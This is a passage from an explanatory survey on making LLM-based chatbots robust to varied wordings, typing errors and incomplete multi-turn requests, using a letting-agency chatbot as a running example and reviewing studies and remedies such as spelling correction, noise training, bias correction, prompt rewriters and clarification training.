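A developer who can fine-tune should start by training on the product's tasks with several templates, either shuffled or one per batch, and add rewordings of users' own messages. An added training objective is worth keeping only if it beats this simpler method on both held-out wordings and a held-out task. None of the models trained in these studies had more than 9 billion parameters, so a developer using a much larger one should first measure whether its performance varies enough across wordings to justify training. For tasks with short answers, such as sorting messages, a vote over several prompt formats is easy to try and requires no training.

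| Method | What it needs | What it improved | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several templates, shuffled or one per batch | Weights, labelled examples, several templates per task | Mean text-overlap score on all four models, worst-prompt score on three | Worst-prompt score on Llama3.1-8B; almost no gain with ranked answers |
| PPCL | The same, with templates that share an answer | Consistency on the training tasks, on the Llama models | Consistency on new tasks with small models; accuracy and gap across formats |
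| CoIN | The same, with at least three such templates | Mean score on Qwen3-8B, slightly | Little or no gain over varied templates on the other models |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | Full fine-tuning and memory for one gradient per template | Per-example variance on two small models | Worst-prompt score; 8B models with LoRA; little gain with ranked answers |
| Batch calibration | A fixed list of answers, their probabilities and a batch of inputs | Accuracy on eight models, gap across formats on six | Tasks where one answer is far more common |
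| Averaging over formats | Answer probabilities and several runs per question | Gap across formats on four of eight models | Accuracy, when one format did badly |
| Voting over formats | Several runs per question and short answers that software can compare | Gap across formats in 19 of 20 cases | Questions that most formats get wrong |

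## Handling typing errors and other noise in the text

A person reads "monhts" as "months" almost without noticing, but a model receives different input for the two spellings. Most of the training methods covered so far used correct wordings, so their results provide little evidence of how models handle misspelled messages.

### How a misspelling changes the tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits other strings into smaller pieces. It may have a single token for "months" but none for "monhts", so the model might receive "mon", "h" and "ts". Lacalamita (2026) explains in *PARSE* that the model then treats the two spellings as different inputs from its first layer onward.

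Models can often understand misspelled words because people make many of the same mistakes online, where much of the training text comes from. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) similarly attributes models' understanding of patients' colloquial language to learning from forums and question-and-answer sites. The rest of the sentence also helps a model identify a misspelled word, because few words fit after "what will I pay in total for six".

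Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied when models fail to recover from typing errors. They altered 10 percent of the words in each prompt, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on reading, common sense and school maths. Both kinds of error lowered accuracy for every model on every task. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on maths fell from 84.5 percent to 70.6 percent with wrong keys and to 56.9 percent with swaps. Typing errors add tokens to a prompt, but so does inserting "um" or "you know", which did little harm, so the added length isn't the main problem.

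The pieces of a broken-up word are still useful to the model. Reducing the weight it gave to unusual tokens lowered maths accuracy by up to 31 points, which suggests that the model uses the pieces to reconstruct the word.

The effect of a typing error depends on where it falls. Among maths problems that the models had solved before typing errors were added, 77 percent of answers became wrong when a character swap fell in a number, compared with 33 percent otherwise. However, a swap can turn 12 into 21, so an answer marked wrong may be correct for the question as typed. These scores therefore reflect both how well the models tolerate misspelling and whether the swaps changed the facts in the problem.

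### Simulating slips of the fingers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoid this problem by leaving numbers alone. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing on physical keyboards in 12 languages. It adds each error as follows:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is three times as likely to get an error as a one-letter word. It skips digits and number words such as "three".
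2. It picks a position in the word, favouring the middle and end.
3. It replaces the character with a neighbouring one, inserts an extra character, deletes one or swaps two. It swaps only characters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
4. It halves the word's weight, which spreads the errors out.

English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences natural when MulTypo added the typos, but only 4.8 when they were added by a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout. MulTypo got the higher rating in every language tested except Arabic.

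The researchers tested 18 open models, nine of them instruction-tuned, on reading comprehension, exam questions, maths, translation and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how much of their average score the instruction-tuned models lost when 10 percent of words contained an error.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
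| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

With errors in 40 percent of words, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' maths scores fell sharply, from about 48 to 33 percent. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised scores but didn't reduce the loss, and instruction-tuned models often lost as much as base models. The effect of errors also varied by language. With errors in 10 percent of words, Gemma's average score rose by 2 percent in English but fell by 11.9 percent in Russian.

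MulTypo may understate the harm that real mistakes do. The researchers also tested Gemma 3 4B on errors from the simpler program and on errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. The model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 comparisons in their table, although they describe MulTypo's effects as generally lying between the other two. On maths with errors in 70 percent of words, it scored 38.8 percent with MulTypo and 16.4 percent with the Wikipedia errors. Some of the Wikipedia edits change a word's meaning, however, so they don't measure typing errors alone. MulTypo also doesn't cover typing on phones, where autocorrect can replace a misspelling with the wrong word.

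### Health questions and realistic error rates

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026, *JMIR AI*) reached a more optimistic conclusion. The study tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, an older kind of language model adapted to medicine, on classifying emotion in tweets and classifying medical abstracts by disease. GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typing errors at nominal rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words.

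Performance improved or fell by less than 5 percent in 151 of 270 results, and fell by more than half in 15. The 270 results include several measures of the same runs, such as accuracy and recall, so they aren't all separate tests. A smaller summary, with 24 results for each kind of change, is easier to interpret.

| Change | Improved | Fell by under 5% | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
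| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Missing words did more harm than misspelled ones, as one would expect if a misspelling leaves most of the information in place. Some of the improvements in score were misleading. For example, one abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour. When an error hit "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected label, and its score rose because the error had obscured the most important word.

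Joshi cites an estimate that about 14 percent of health search queries contain a typing error. Chat messages are longer, so a larger share of them probably contain one. But tests that damage 40 or 70 percent of words are stress tests and don't show what happens to a typical user.

Deliberately chosen errors say even less about ordinary users. An adversarial test tries many misspellings and keeps the one that does the most damage. If a random error had a 2 percent chance of changing the answer, and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would find a harmful one 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This matters for security, but a tenant typing in a hurry makes only one attempt. (Typing errors can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request, which a later section covers.)

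### Recent models still lose accuracy

Zhu and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, again with errors in 10 percent of words. The table gives average accuracy on the same four benchmarks.

| Model | No errors | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
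| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, because an early misreading carries through more steps. But they tested the commercial models on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two GPT-5.4 settings is uncertain. In a separate maths test, GPT-4o's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 42 to 50 percent when they added wrong keystrokes, which shows how noisy such small samples are.

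Romanou and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5. Written reasoning reduced the average drop in its score from 2.79 to 2.38 points across three kinds of word-level change, including typing errors. Typing errors alone lowered its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by about 2 percent.

A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well it handles errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models on requests to voice assistants. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on text without errors, but errors lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's, which fell by 1.3 points. Other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The comparison used a single random set of errors, so the exact figures could change in a rerun.

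### Medical advice that changes with the writing

For a patient, whether a typing error changes a model's advice matters more than whether it changes the answer to an exam question. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered messages from cancer patients and posts from a medical forum. They asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or get a test or other resource. The table shows how much more often recommendations changed after each alteration, in percentage points.

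| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I suppose") | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Colourful language had a larger effect than typing errors on all three questions. It increased mistaken advice to manage at home by 5.9 points, compared with 1.8 for typing errors. These models are old, and a Llama model made the stylistic changes, which may have altered some medical content. A patient who says "maybe" also gives weaker evidence of a symptom, so some change in the advice could be right.

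Comparing models with people helps to judge how much change in a model's answers is reasonable. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered the same three questions as the models. Changes of style or gender altered the students' choices less than the models'. The students agreed with one another only moderately, and the study didn't include typing errors.

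### Correcting the text first

Running a spelling checker on the message before the model reads it is probably the first remedy a builder would try, but the results are disappointing. With Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues found that a checker recovered 30 percent of the accuracy lost to wrong-key errors on yes/no questions about a passage, and 13 percent on maths. When the errors were swapped letters, the checker lowered accuracy on both tasks. The test had only 100 questions per task, so the 30 percent recovery amounts to three questions.

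Asking the model to repair the text itself was riskier. It recovered half the loss from wrong keys on maths, but on the yes/no questions accuracy fell from 73 to 13 percent. The researchers blame rewritten passages. Since guessing would give about 50 percent, the model probably often failed to give a usable yes or no at all. (The next section covers the rewriting of whole requests.)

A more careful corrector uses a word's tokens to judge whether it is suspicious, then replaces suspicious words with close dictionary words. It restored the original word only 67 to 70 percent of the time and gave no reliable gain in any of eight combinations of model and task. A wrong correction can do more harm than a misspelling such as "monhts", because a correctly spelled wrong word doesn't look like an error.

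Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter often produces another valid syllable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a correction model that received a badly mistyped question asking which description of accounting information is incorrect. The model returned a fluent question about information that left out the word "accounting". On maths problems, the same model produced empty or endlessly repeating text even when the input had no errors.

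Other kinds of text are risky to correct for similar reasons, although the studies above didn't measure how often correction damages them:

- **Drug names.** Hydroxyzine treats itching and hydralazine treats high blood pressure. A corrector that guesses between them from a misspelling hides the uncertainty from the model. It may also replace a newer name, such as voxelotor, with an ordinary word.
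- **Code.** A program runs perfectly well with a variable called "lenght", provided the spelling is the same everywhere. Correcting it in one place breaks the program. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) put typing errors only in the plain-language description of each coding task, because errors elsewhere would corrupt the program's syntax.
- **People's names.** If a corrector changes "Jon Smyth" to "John Smith", the letting agency's chatbot may open the wrong lease.
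- **Dialect.** In African American English, "the boiler be making noise" means that it does so regularly. Changing "be" to "is" turns a recurring fault into one happening now.

Models can still treat dialect speakers differently when their text is left uncorrected. Lacalamita found that typing errors and dialect both changed which films three models recommended and how appropriate the models rated sharing information. The thesis also cites work in which training on human preferences widened the performance gap between varieties of English from about 1 percent to as much as 17.1 percent. Fixing this problem requires a better model, since the dialect speaker has made no error.

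A builder who still wants a corrector should exempt names, numbers, code and specialist terms, and give the model the original message alongside the corrected one.

### Telling the model to expect errors

Adding "the message may contain typing errors" to the application prompt is easy, but it doesn't seem to help much. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, such a warning made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse in all four conditions. Lee and Lee tried it on four models, together with other remedies. The table shows their results for A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, on exam questions.

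| Method | No errors | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Correct the text first | 49.5% | 45.0% |
| Warn of typing errors | 50.8% | 46.9% |
| Reason step by step | 57.1% | 52.5% |
| Reason only when a detector finds errors | 49.6% | 49.8% |

The warning helped Qwen3-4B the most, but on Korean maths problems without errors it cut the model's accuracy from 34 to 18 percent.

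Step-by-step reasoning gave the highest scores. It helped more on clean questions than on mistyped ones, so the gap between them grew from 3.3 to 4.6 points, but users who make errors still benefit. To save computation, the last method asks for reasoning only when a simple classifier on the model's internal state finds signs of typing errors. Across the four models, this cut average output by about 37 percent compared with reasoning every time. The method needs access to the model's internal state, which commercial services rarely provide.

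### Training on noisy text

Fine-tuning on misspelled messages follows the same logic as training on several wordings. The letting agency's developer could make a few mistyped copies of each answered email, pair them with the original correct answer, and train on the clean and mistyped versions together. Numbers should stay unchanged in the copies so that the answer is still correct. As with rewordings, the test cases should come from another source, ideally messages with real typing errors.

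The idea of training models to tolerate typing errors deserves more direct evidence than it has. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made GPT-2 more robust to typing errors, but GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. In the earlier CoIN experiments, training on correct rewordings also improved results on misspelled instructions. Zhu and colleagues point to, but didn't test, a related method that randomly varies how the tokenizer splits words during training so that the model gets used to unusual pieces.

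### Correcting the shift inside the model

If noise moves the model's internal values in a consistent direction, a developer can measure that movement and subtract it. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, develop this idea. Let *M*(*x*) be one of the model's internal values or output scores for a clean input *x*, and let *δ* be a random disturbance. The bias is the average change that the disturbance causes:

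bias(*x*) = E[*M*(*x* + *δ*) − *M*(*x*)].

Suppose the letting agency's system sends messages that score above zero to the repairs desk and all others to the rent desk. A clean repair request scores 0.5. Four mistyped copies score −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. Their average is −0.2, which is 0.7 below the clean score, so the bias is −0.7. Subtracting −0.7 raises the copies to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and all four go to the repairs desk. But the same correction would raise a clean message about rent from −0.4 to 0.3 and send it to the repairs desk too.

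The researchers also derive a limit on how far the value can move. With probability at least 1 − *φ*, none of *m* inputs moves by more than

*ε* = *C* + √(*Vm*/*φ*),

where *C* is the largest bias for any of the inputs and *V* is an upper limit on the variance of the movement. Subtracting a constant reduces *C* but leaves the random scatter, *V*, unchanged.

A single constant often failed. In the paper's main example task, the search found a suitable one for only two of six combinations of model and noise. The better method uses a form of linear regression to predict a separate correction for each input from the model's internal features. It learns from pairs of clean and noisy inputs, doesn't need correct answers, and adds almost no computation once fitted.

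Zhou and colleagues tested it on classification tasks where the models did well with clean text but lost accuracy with noise. The noise included typing errors, as well as invisible characters and formatting marks that few people would type. The first and last columns are percentages of the accuracy on clean text.

| Model | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of that loss recovered | Accuracy lost on clean text |
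|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

For Llama, the correction gains about 14 percent on noisy messages and loses about 16 percent on clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than half of all messages are noisy. By the same rough calculation, the threshold is about 48 percent for Olmo and 42 percent for Qwen. The paper reports a net gain over clean and noisy examples combined, but 200 noisy versions were created for each clean example. If only one message in seven has an error, applying the correction to every message would do more harm than good. An added penalty can limit the damage to clean text. A detector like Lee and Lee's could also switch the correction on only when needed, though neither paper tests that combination.

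The correction doesn't help when noise moves the score in no consistent direction, or when it moves the score towards the right answer. In one test with altered formats, the correction lowered Olmo's accuracy on both clean and noisy prompts. It also requires access to the model's weights. The evidence for written answers is preliminary. On maths problems, correcting Qwen's early layers recovered 63 to 69 percent of the loss, while correcting a late layer made the loss much worse.

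### Models that read bytes

The last remedy is to replace the tokenizer. A byte-level model, such as Google's ByT5, reads text as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store characters. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so "months" and "monhts" are both six bytes long and differ in only two places. The misspelling therefore doesn't break a familiar unit into unfamiliar ones.

A byte-level model has more steps to process than a token-based one, unless its design groups the bytes again. For example, "The rent is 1,200 euros a month." takes 32 bytes but only about ten tokens. Builders would also have to choose a different model, which few would do just to handle typing errors. Zhu and colleagues consider this approach among the most promising, but they don't test it.

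## Handling requests that leave things out or get them wrong

Correcting or paraphrasing a message can't supply a fact that the user left out. If a user asks, "The rent is 1,200 euros a month. What will I pay in total?", the answer is 3,600 euros for a three-month stay and 14,400 euros for a twelve-month stay, and rewording the question won't reveal how long the user plans to stay.

Information theory has a general form of this argument. Let *I* be what the user wants, *X* the message and *f*(*X*) any rewriting of it. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and

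*H*(*I* | *f*(*X*)) ≥ *H*(*I* | *X*).

Suppose half of the people who send this message want six months, 30 percent want three and 20 percent want twelve. The uncertainty is about 1.49 bits, and rewriting the message can't reduce it because rewriting adds no information. If a rewriter inserts "for six months", the request becomes clear and complete but is wrong for half of the tenants. The model that answers it has no sign that the number of months was missing.

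The fact has to come from somewhere else, such as the tenant or a signed lease on file. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* and propose the user's past conversations as another source.

### Choosing a response

A chatbot that receives an incomplete or incorrect request can respond in several ways.

| Response | Example | When it is right |
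|---|---|---|
| Assume and say so | "Assuming you'll pay in euros, six months cost 7,200." | One reading is much more likely than the others, and a mistake is easy to correct |
| Ask | "How many months will you stay?" | The answer depends on the fact, the user knows it, and a wrong answer would be costly |
| Answer for several cases | "3,600 euros for three months, 7,200 for six, 14,400 for twelve." | There are few possibilities and each answer is short |
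| Correct a false premise | "The rent is 1,200 euros a month, not a year, so six months cost 7,200." | The system has reliable information that contradicts the user |

The choice between assuming and asking depends on probabilities and costs. If *q* is the probability that the most likely reading is right, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the question.

Suppose a wrong total causes a tenant 20 times as much trouble as a question. If the chatbot's best guess for the length of stay is right half the time, guessing causes on average 10 times as much trouble as asking (0.5 × 20), so the chatbot should ask. If 99 percent of tenants pay in euros, assuming euros causes on average only 0.2 times as much trouble as asking (0.01 × 20), and a question about the currency would waste their time. Stating the assumption reduces the trouble further because the tenant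 can notice a mistake.

This rule assumes the user can supply the fact. Patients who don't know which symptoms matter, like many of Bean and colleagues' participants, need a specific question, such as whether the headache started suddenly. The model can avoid the wait by answering for several cases, but this quickly becomes unwieldy, since two missing facts with three likely values each require nine answers.

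### Rewriting the request automatically

Some systems put a second model between the user and the main model to rewrite each message as a better prompt. This is attractive because the builder takes on the work of improving prompts, and the user doesn't have to learn anything.

Jin, Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (August 2026). "Prompt privilege" is their term for the advantage of people who know how to word a request well. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite MedQA's multiple-choice medical questions in three styles: the simple, slightly vague language of someone with low literacy, everyday English, and the precise language of an educated person without medical training. For a fourth style, "prompt engineer", they put instructions to reason systematically before the unchanged question. GPT-5.4-mini answered every version. The researchers then passed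 all four styles through their rewriter, the Prompt Equity Transformer (PET), and tested the model again.

| Style | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam question | 82.6% | not rewritten |
| Low literacy | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Everyday user | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated user | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Prompt engineer | 83.4% | 83.9% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that prompt privilege is measurable and that PET reduces it, but the evidence for both claims is weak. Of the ten pairs of styles they compared before rewriting, only low literacy and prompt engineer differed significantly. That result was narrowly significant, with a difference of 1.0 point and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9. Ten independent comparisons between equally good styles would produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), though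 the exact figure differs here because the comparisons overlap.

That pair also differs in more than wording, because only the prompt engineer style included reasoning instructions. The three styles that differ only in language were within half a point of each other. A builder could put those instructions in the application prompt.

The instructions may also explain part of PET's benefit. According to the paper, PET adds standard reasoning guidance to each request, and it raised the low-literacy style to 83.4 percent, the same as the prompt engineer style before PET. Adding this guidance to every style without rewriting the requests would show how much the rewriting contributes.

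After rewriting, none of the differences between styles was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the styles had become equal. Prompt engineer still led low literacy by 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 points in favour of low literacy to 1.8 in favour of prompt engineer. The interval includes both zero and the original gap of 1.0, so the data are compatible with PET having no effect on the disparity. To show near equality, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as half a point, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

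They also propose a Prompt Equity Score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of the styles' accuracies to their mean. A score of 1 means all styles have the same accuracy, and the score before rewriting was 0.9959. Like other measures that compare averages, it can miss changes in individual answers.

The study involved no real users, and GPT-5.5 wrote the styles under rules that forbade it to remove any clinical fact. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results compare synthetic styles and don't measure disparities between real groups. The results are rather encouraging for error-free variants, because GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy barely depended on style, but they don't show how well the model handles requests from users who leave facts out.

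A rewriter can reasonably clarify and reorganize a request using only the information already in it. PET, for example, changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen" and sorted a long account into sections such as history and current medications. The researchers warn that a rewriter could drop clinical details or add an unsupported interpretation of an ambiguous request. They say PET aims to improve performance while keeping the rewrite similar in meaning to the original, but a similarity threshold might not catch a change from six weeks to six months.

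### Trained rewriters and a test with real users

A rewriter can also learn from examples of what people prefer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, started with about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. ChatGPT compared the two responses and revised the prompt to ask for whatever made the preferred one better. The researchers then trained a small Llama 2 model to produce the revised prompt from the original alone.

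With GPT-4 as the judge, answers to the rewritten prompts won more often than answers to the originals for every model in the main comparison. The average margin was 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. GPT-4's average depends heavily on one of the four test sets, where the margin was 28 points. On the other three it was between 2 and 6. The method learns what people usually want, which helps when a user would have welcomed a fuller answer, but it can't learn what one particular tenant left out.

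*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) reports that rewriting weak prompts from real chatbot conversations led to better responses. The rewrites worked better in longer conversations, where earlier messages gave more evidence of what the user needed. The models often had to make plausible assumptions about the user's goals.

The only randomised experiment here in which people wrote the prompts gave a much less favourable result. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. One group used DALL-E 2 and another used the newer DALL-E 3. A third group also used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 first rewrote their prompts without telling them, as the product did by default.

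When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts for DALL-E 3, it often added details or subtly changed what they had asked for. On a measure of similarity to the target picture, DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 without the rewriting and by only 0.0069 with it. Rewriting thus removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage, with a confidence interval from 40 to 76 percent. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers couldn't completely turn off rewriting in the group meant to go without it.

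Copying a picture is an unusually strict task because any invented detail makes the result worse. Someone who wants "a nice picture of a harbour" might welcome the additions. The experiment also dates from December 2023, and a newer model might rewrite more faithfully. But people in the second group improved their results by adapting their prompts to what they saw, which is harder when a hidden program changes each prompt. Builders who use a rewriter should at least show users the new version and, as with a spelling corrector, also give the main model the original.

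### When the facts arrive one at a time

Asking the user gets the missing fact from the person who knows it, but the model then has to combine the reply with the earlier messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) found that models were bad at this.

The experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries, maths and summaries. The researchers split each instruction into separate facts. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one fact per message. In one maths problem, it first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, it says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two every 15 minutes. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models each original instruction whole and, in a separate test, all its facts as a list in one message.

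Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 percent lower when the models received the facts one at a time than when they received the original instruction. When they received the same facts together in a list, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction into facts had lost little information. Scores fell even in two-message conversations.

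The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. For each instruction, the researchers compared a good run (the 90th percentile of ten) with a bad one (the 10th percentile). The good runs scored 16 percent lower than with complete instructions, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess the missing facts, offer a full solution too early and then keep building on it after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. In the letting agency's case, the chatbot might assume a year's stay, quote 14,400 euros and later adjust that figure instead of recalculating for six months.

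The simulated users were cooperative and eventually supplied every fact, and each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. Real users are less orderly, so Laban and Hayashi think their results probably understate the problem. On the other hand, few people reveal a request in such small pieces, and the researchers didn't tell the models that more facts would follow.

Repeating the facts helped only partly. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

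| Model | Complete instruction | One fact per message | Each message repeats earlier facts | Final message repeats all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The last method works best but requires knowing which message is the final one, and software in a live conversation can't know that.

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank only from 39 to 33 percent, although some models lost just 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on four tasks, where it averaged 91.1 percent with complete instructions (calculated from the individual scores) and 48.5 percent when the facts came one at a time. Its score fell even though the researchers put the facts in a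 more natural order.

Liu and colleagues raised the second figure to 72.6 percent with a rewriter that turns the whole conversation into one complete request. The rewriter used rules that another model had written by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. One rule was to collect every number the user had given and ignore the assistant's guesses. With GPT-4o-mini, this method averaged 73.9 percent, while an ordinary summary of the conversation averaged 54.7 percent.

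This is consistent with the argument that rewriting can't restore a missing fact, because by the end of these conversations the user has supplied every fact and the rewriter only has to collect them.

### Training a model to wait for the facts

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to answer as well in a conversation as they do when they get everything at once. They used five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and school maths problems split into facts. Training had two stages:

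1. The model practised on conversations in which it waited or asked for a specific missing fact, and answered only once it had everything.
2. The original model received all the facts in one list, while the model in training received them one message at a time. The training reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their output distributions on the final answer.

The second stage is a consistency objective like PPCL's, but it compares two ways of delivering the same facts. It applies only to the final answer, when both versions of the model have complete information, so it doesn't teach the model to give a confident total before it knows the length of stay.

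Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.5 percent when given the facts in a list and 44.7 percent when given one fact per message. The first stage of training raised the lower score to 55.6 percent, but models trained only this far tended to keep waiting when they should have answered. The second stage raised it to 71.7 percent. Across the five models, training closed 75 to 100 percent of the gap between the two formats, and most models used fewer tokens per conversation. However, the smallest model's score on the list version fell from 60.2 to 52.6 percent.

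Chen and colleagues also tried four methods that needed no training, including an instruction to wait for all the information, but these helped little and sometimes made things worse. The developer can name the fact the chatbot needs in the letting agency's application prompt. This is probably easier to follow than a general instruction to wait, but the developer still has to check that the chatbot follows it.

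### Rewarding the whole conversation

Ordinary preference training rewards the next reply, which favours an immediate answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each reply by what it led to. For each possible reply, a model playing the user continued the conversation for a few turns. In simplified form, the reward is

average over continuations of [task success − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + rating of the interaction],

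where *λ* sets the penalty for length and another model supplies the rating. "How long will you stay?" contains no total, so a reward for immediate success would be zero. But in the simulated continuation the tenant says six months and gets the right total, so the question earns a good score.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. In simulated conversations about hard maths problems, the original model was right 11.0 percent of the time without the instructions and 12.5 percent with them, while the best trained version was right 16.5 percent of the time. The reported average improvement of 18.5 percent in task performance is relative, and the absolute gains are a few percentage points.

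Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent. People also spent 15.6 percent less time with it than with the model instructed to ask questions. The researchers attribute that model's slowness to unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder form of this fault, as one user had to repeat information. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, which suits an assistant that asks questions, and a tenant who wants one figure may have less patience for them.

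### The cost of needless questions

A separate test measured how often models ask for clarification when they should. It used a dataset that labels each question as ambiguous or clear, and CollabLLM received no extra training for the test.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16.3% | 90.4% |
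| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Training made the model ask for clarification more than three times as often when a question was ambiguous. It also raised the share of clear questions that led to a needless request from about 10 to 28 percent. If a wrong guess and a needless question are equally bad, the trained model does better only when at least a third of users' messages are ambiguous. If a wrong guess is five times as bad, it does better when at least about 9 percent are.

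Later work tries to improve both the timing and the content of questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models under instructions to clarify either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Their training gives one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous and another for asking something useful. The second reward is, in simplified notation,

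log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

If the tenant's reply "six months" raises the probability of the correct total from 0.3 to 0.95, the question scores about 1.15. A vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" scores zero if the tenant replies "It's a nice flat", because the probability stays at 0.3.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes similar training for software tasks. The researchers removed information from real bug reports and trained a model to ask for it. After training on 3,000 examples, the model often asked generic questions or asked about details already in the report, so they added reinforcement learning to discourage both. They also had to filter out training questions that mentioned details found only in the full report, since a reader of the shortened version couldn't have known to ask about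 them.

Developers need test conversations that mark when the model should answer, and these labels are easy to get wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) started with 504 conversations that reveal one fact at a time, with every point labelled as answerable or not. Human reviewers found that some of the facts labelled as necessary only confirmed what anyone would assume by default. After repairs and removals, 423 remained. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user supplies everything early, so a model can't do well just by waiting for the last message. A letting agency's test set also needs some conversations where the user supplies everything early and others where they don't, with the length of stay labelled as necessary and the currency as unnecessary because it can be assumed.

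### False statements in the request

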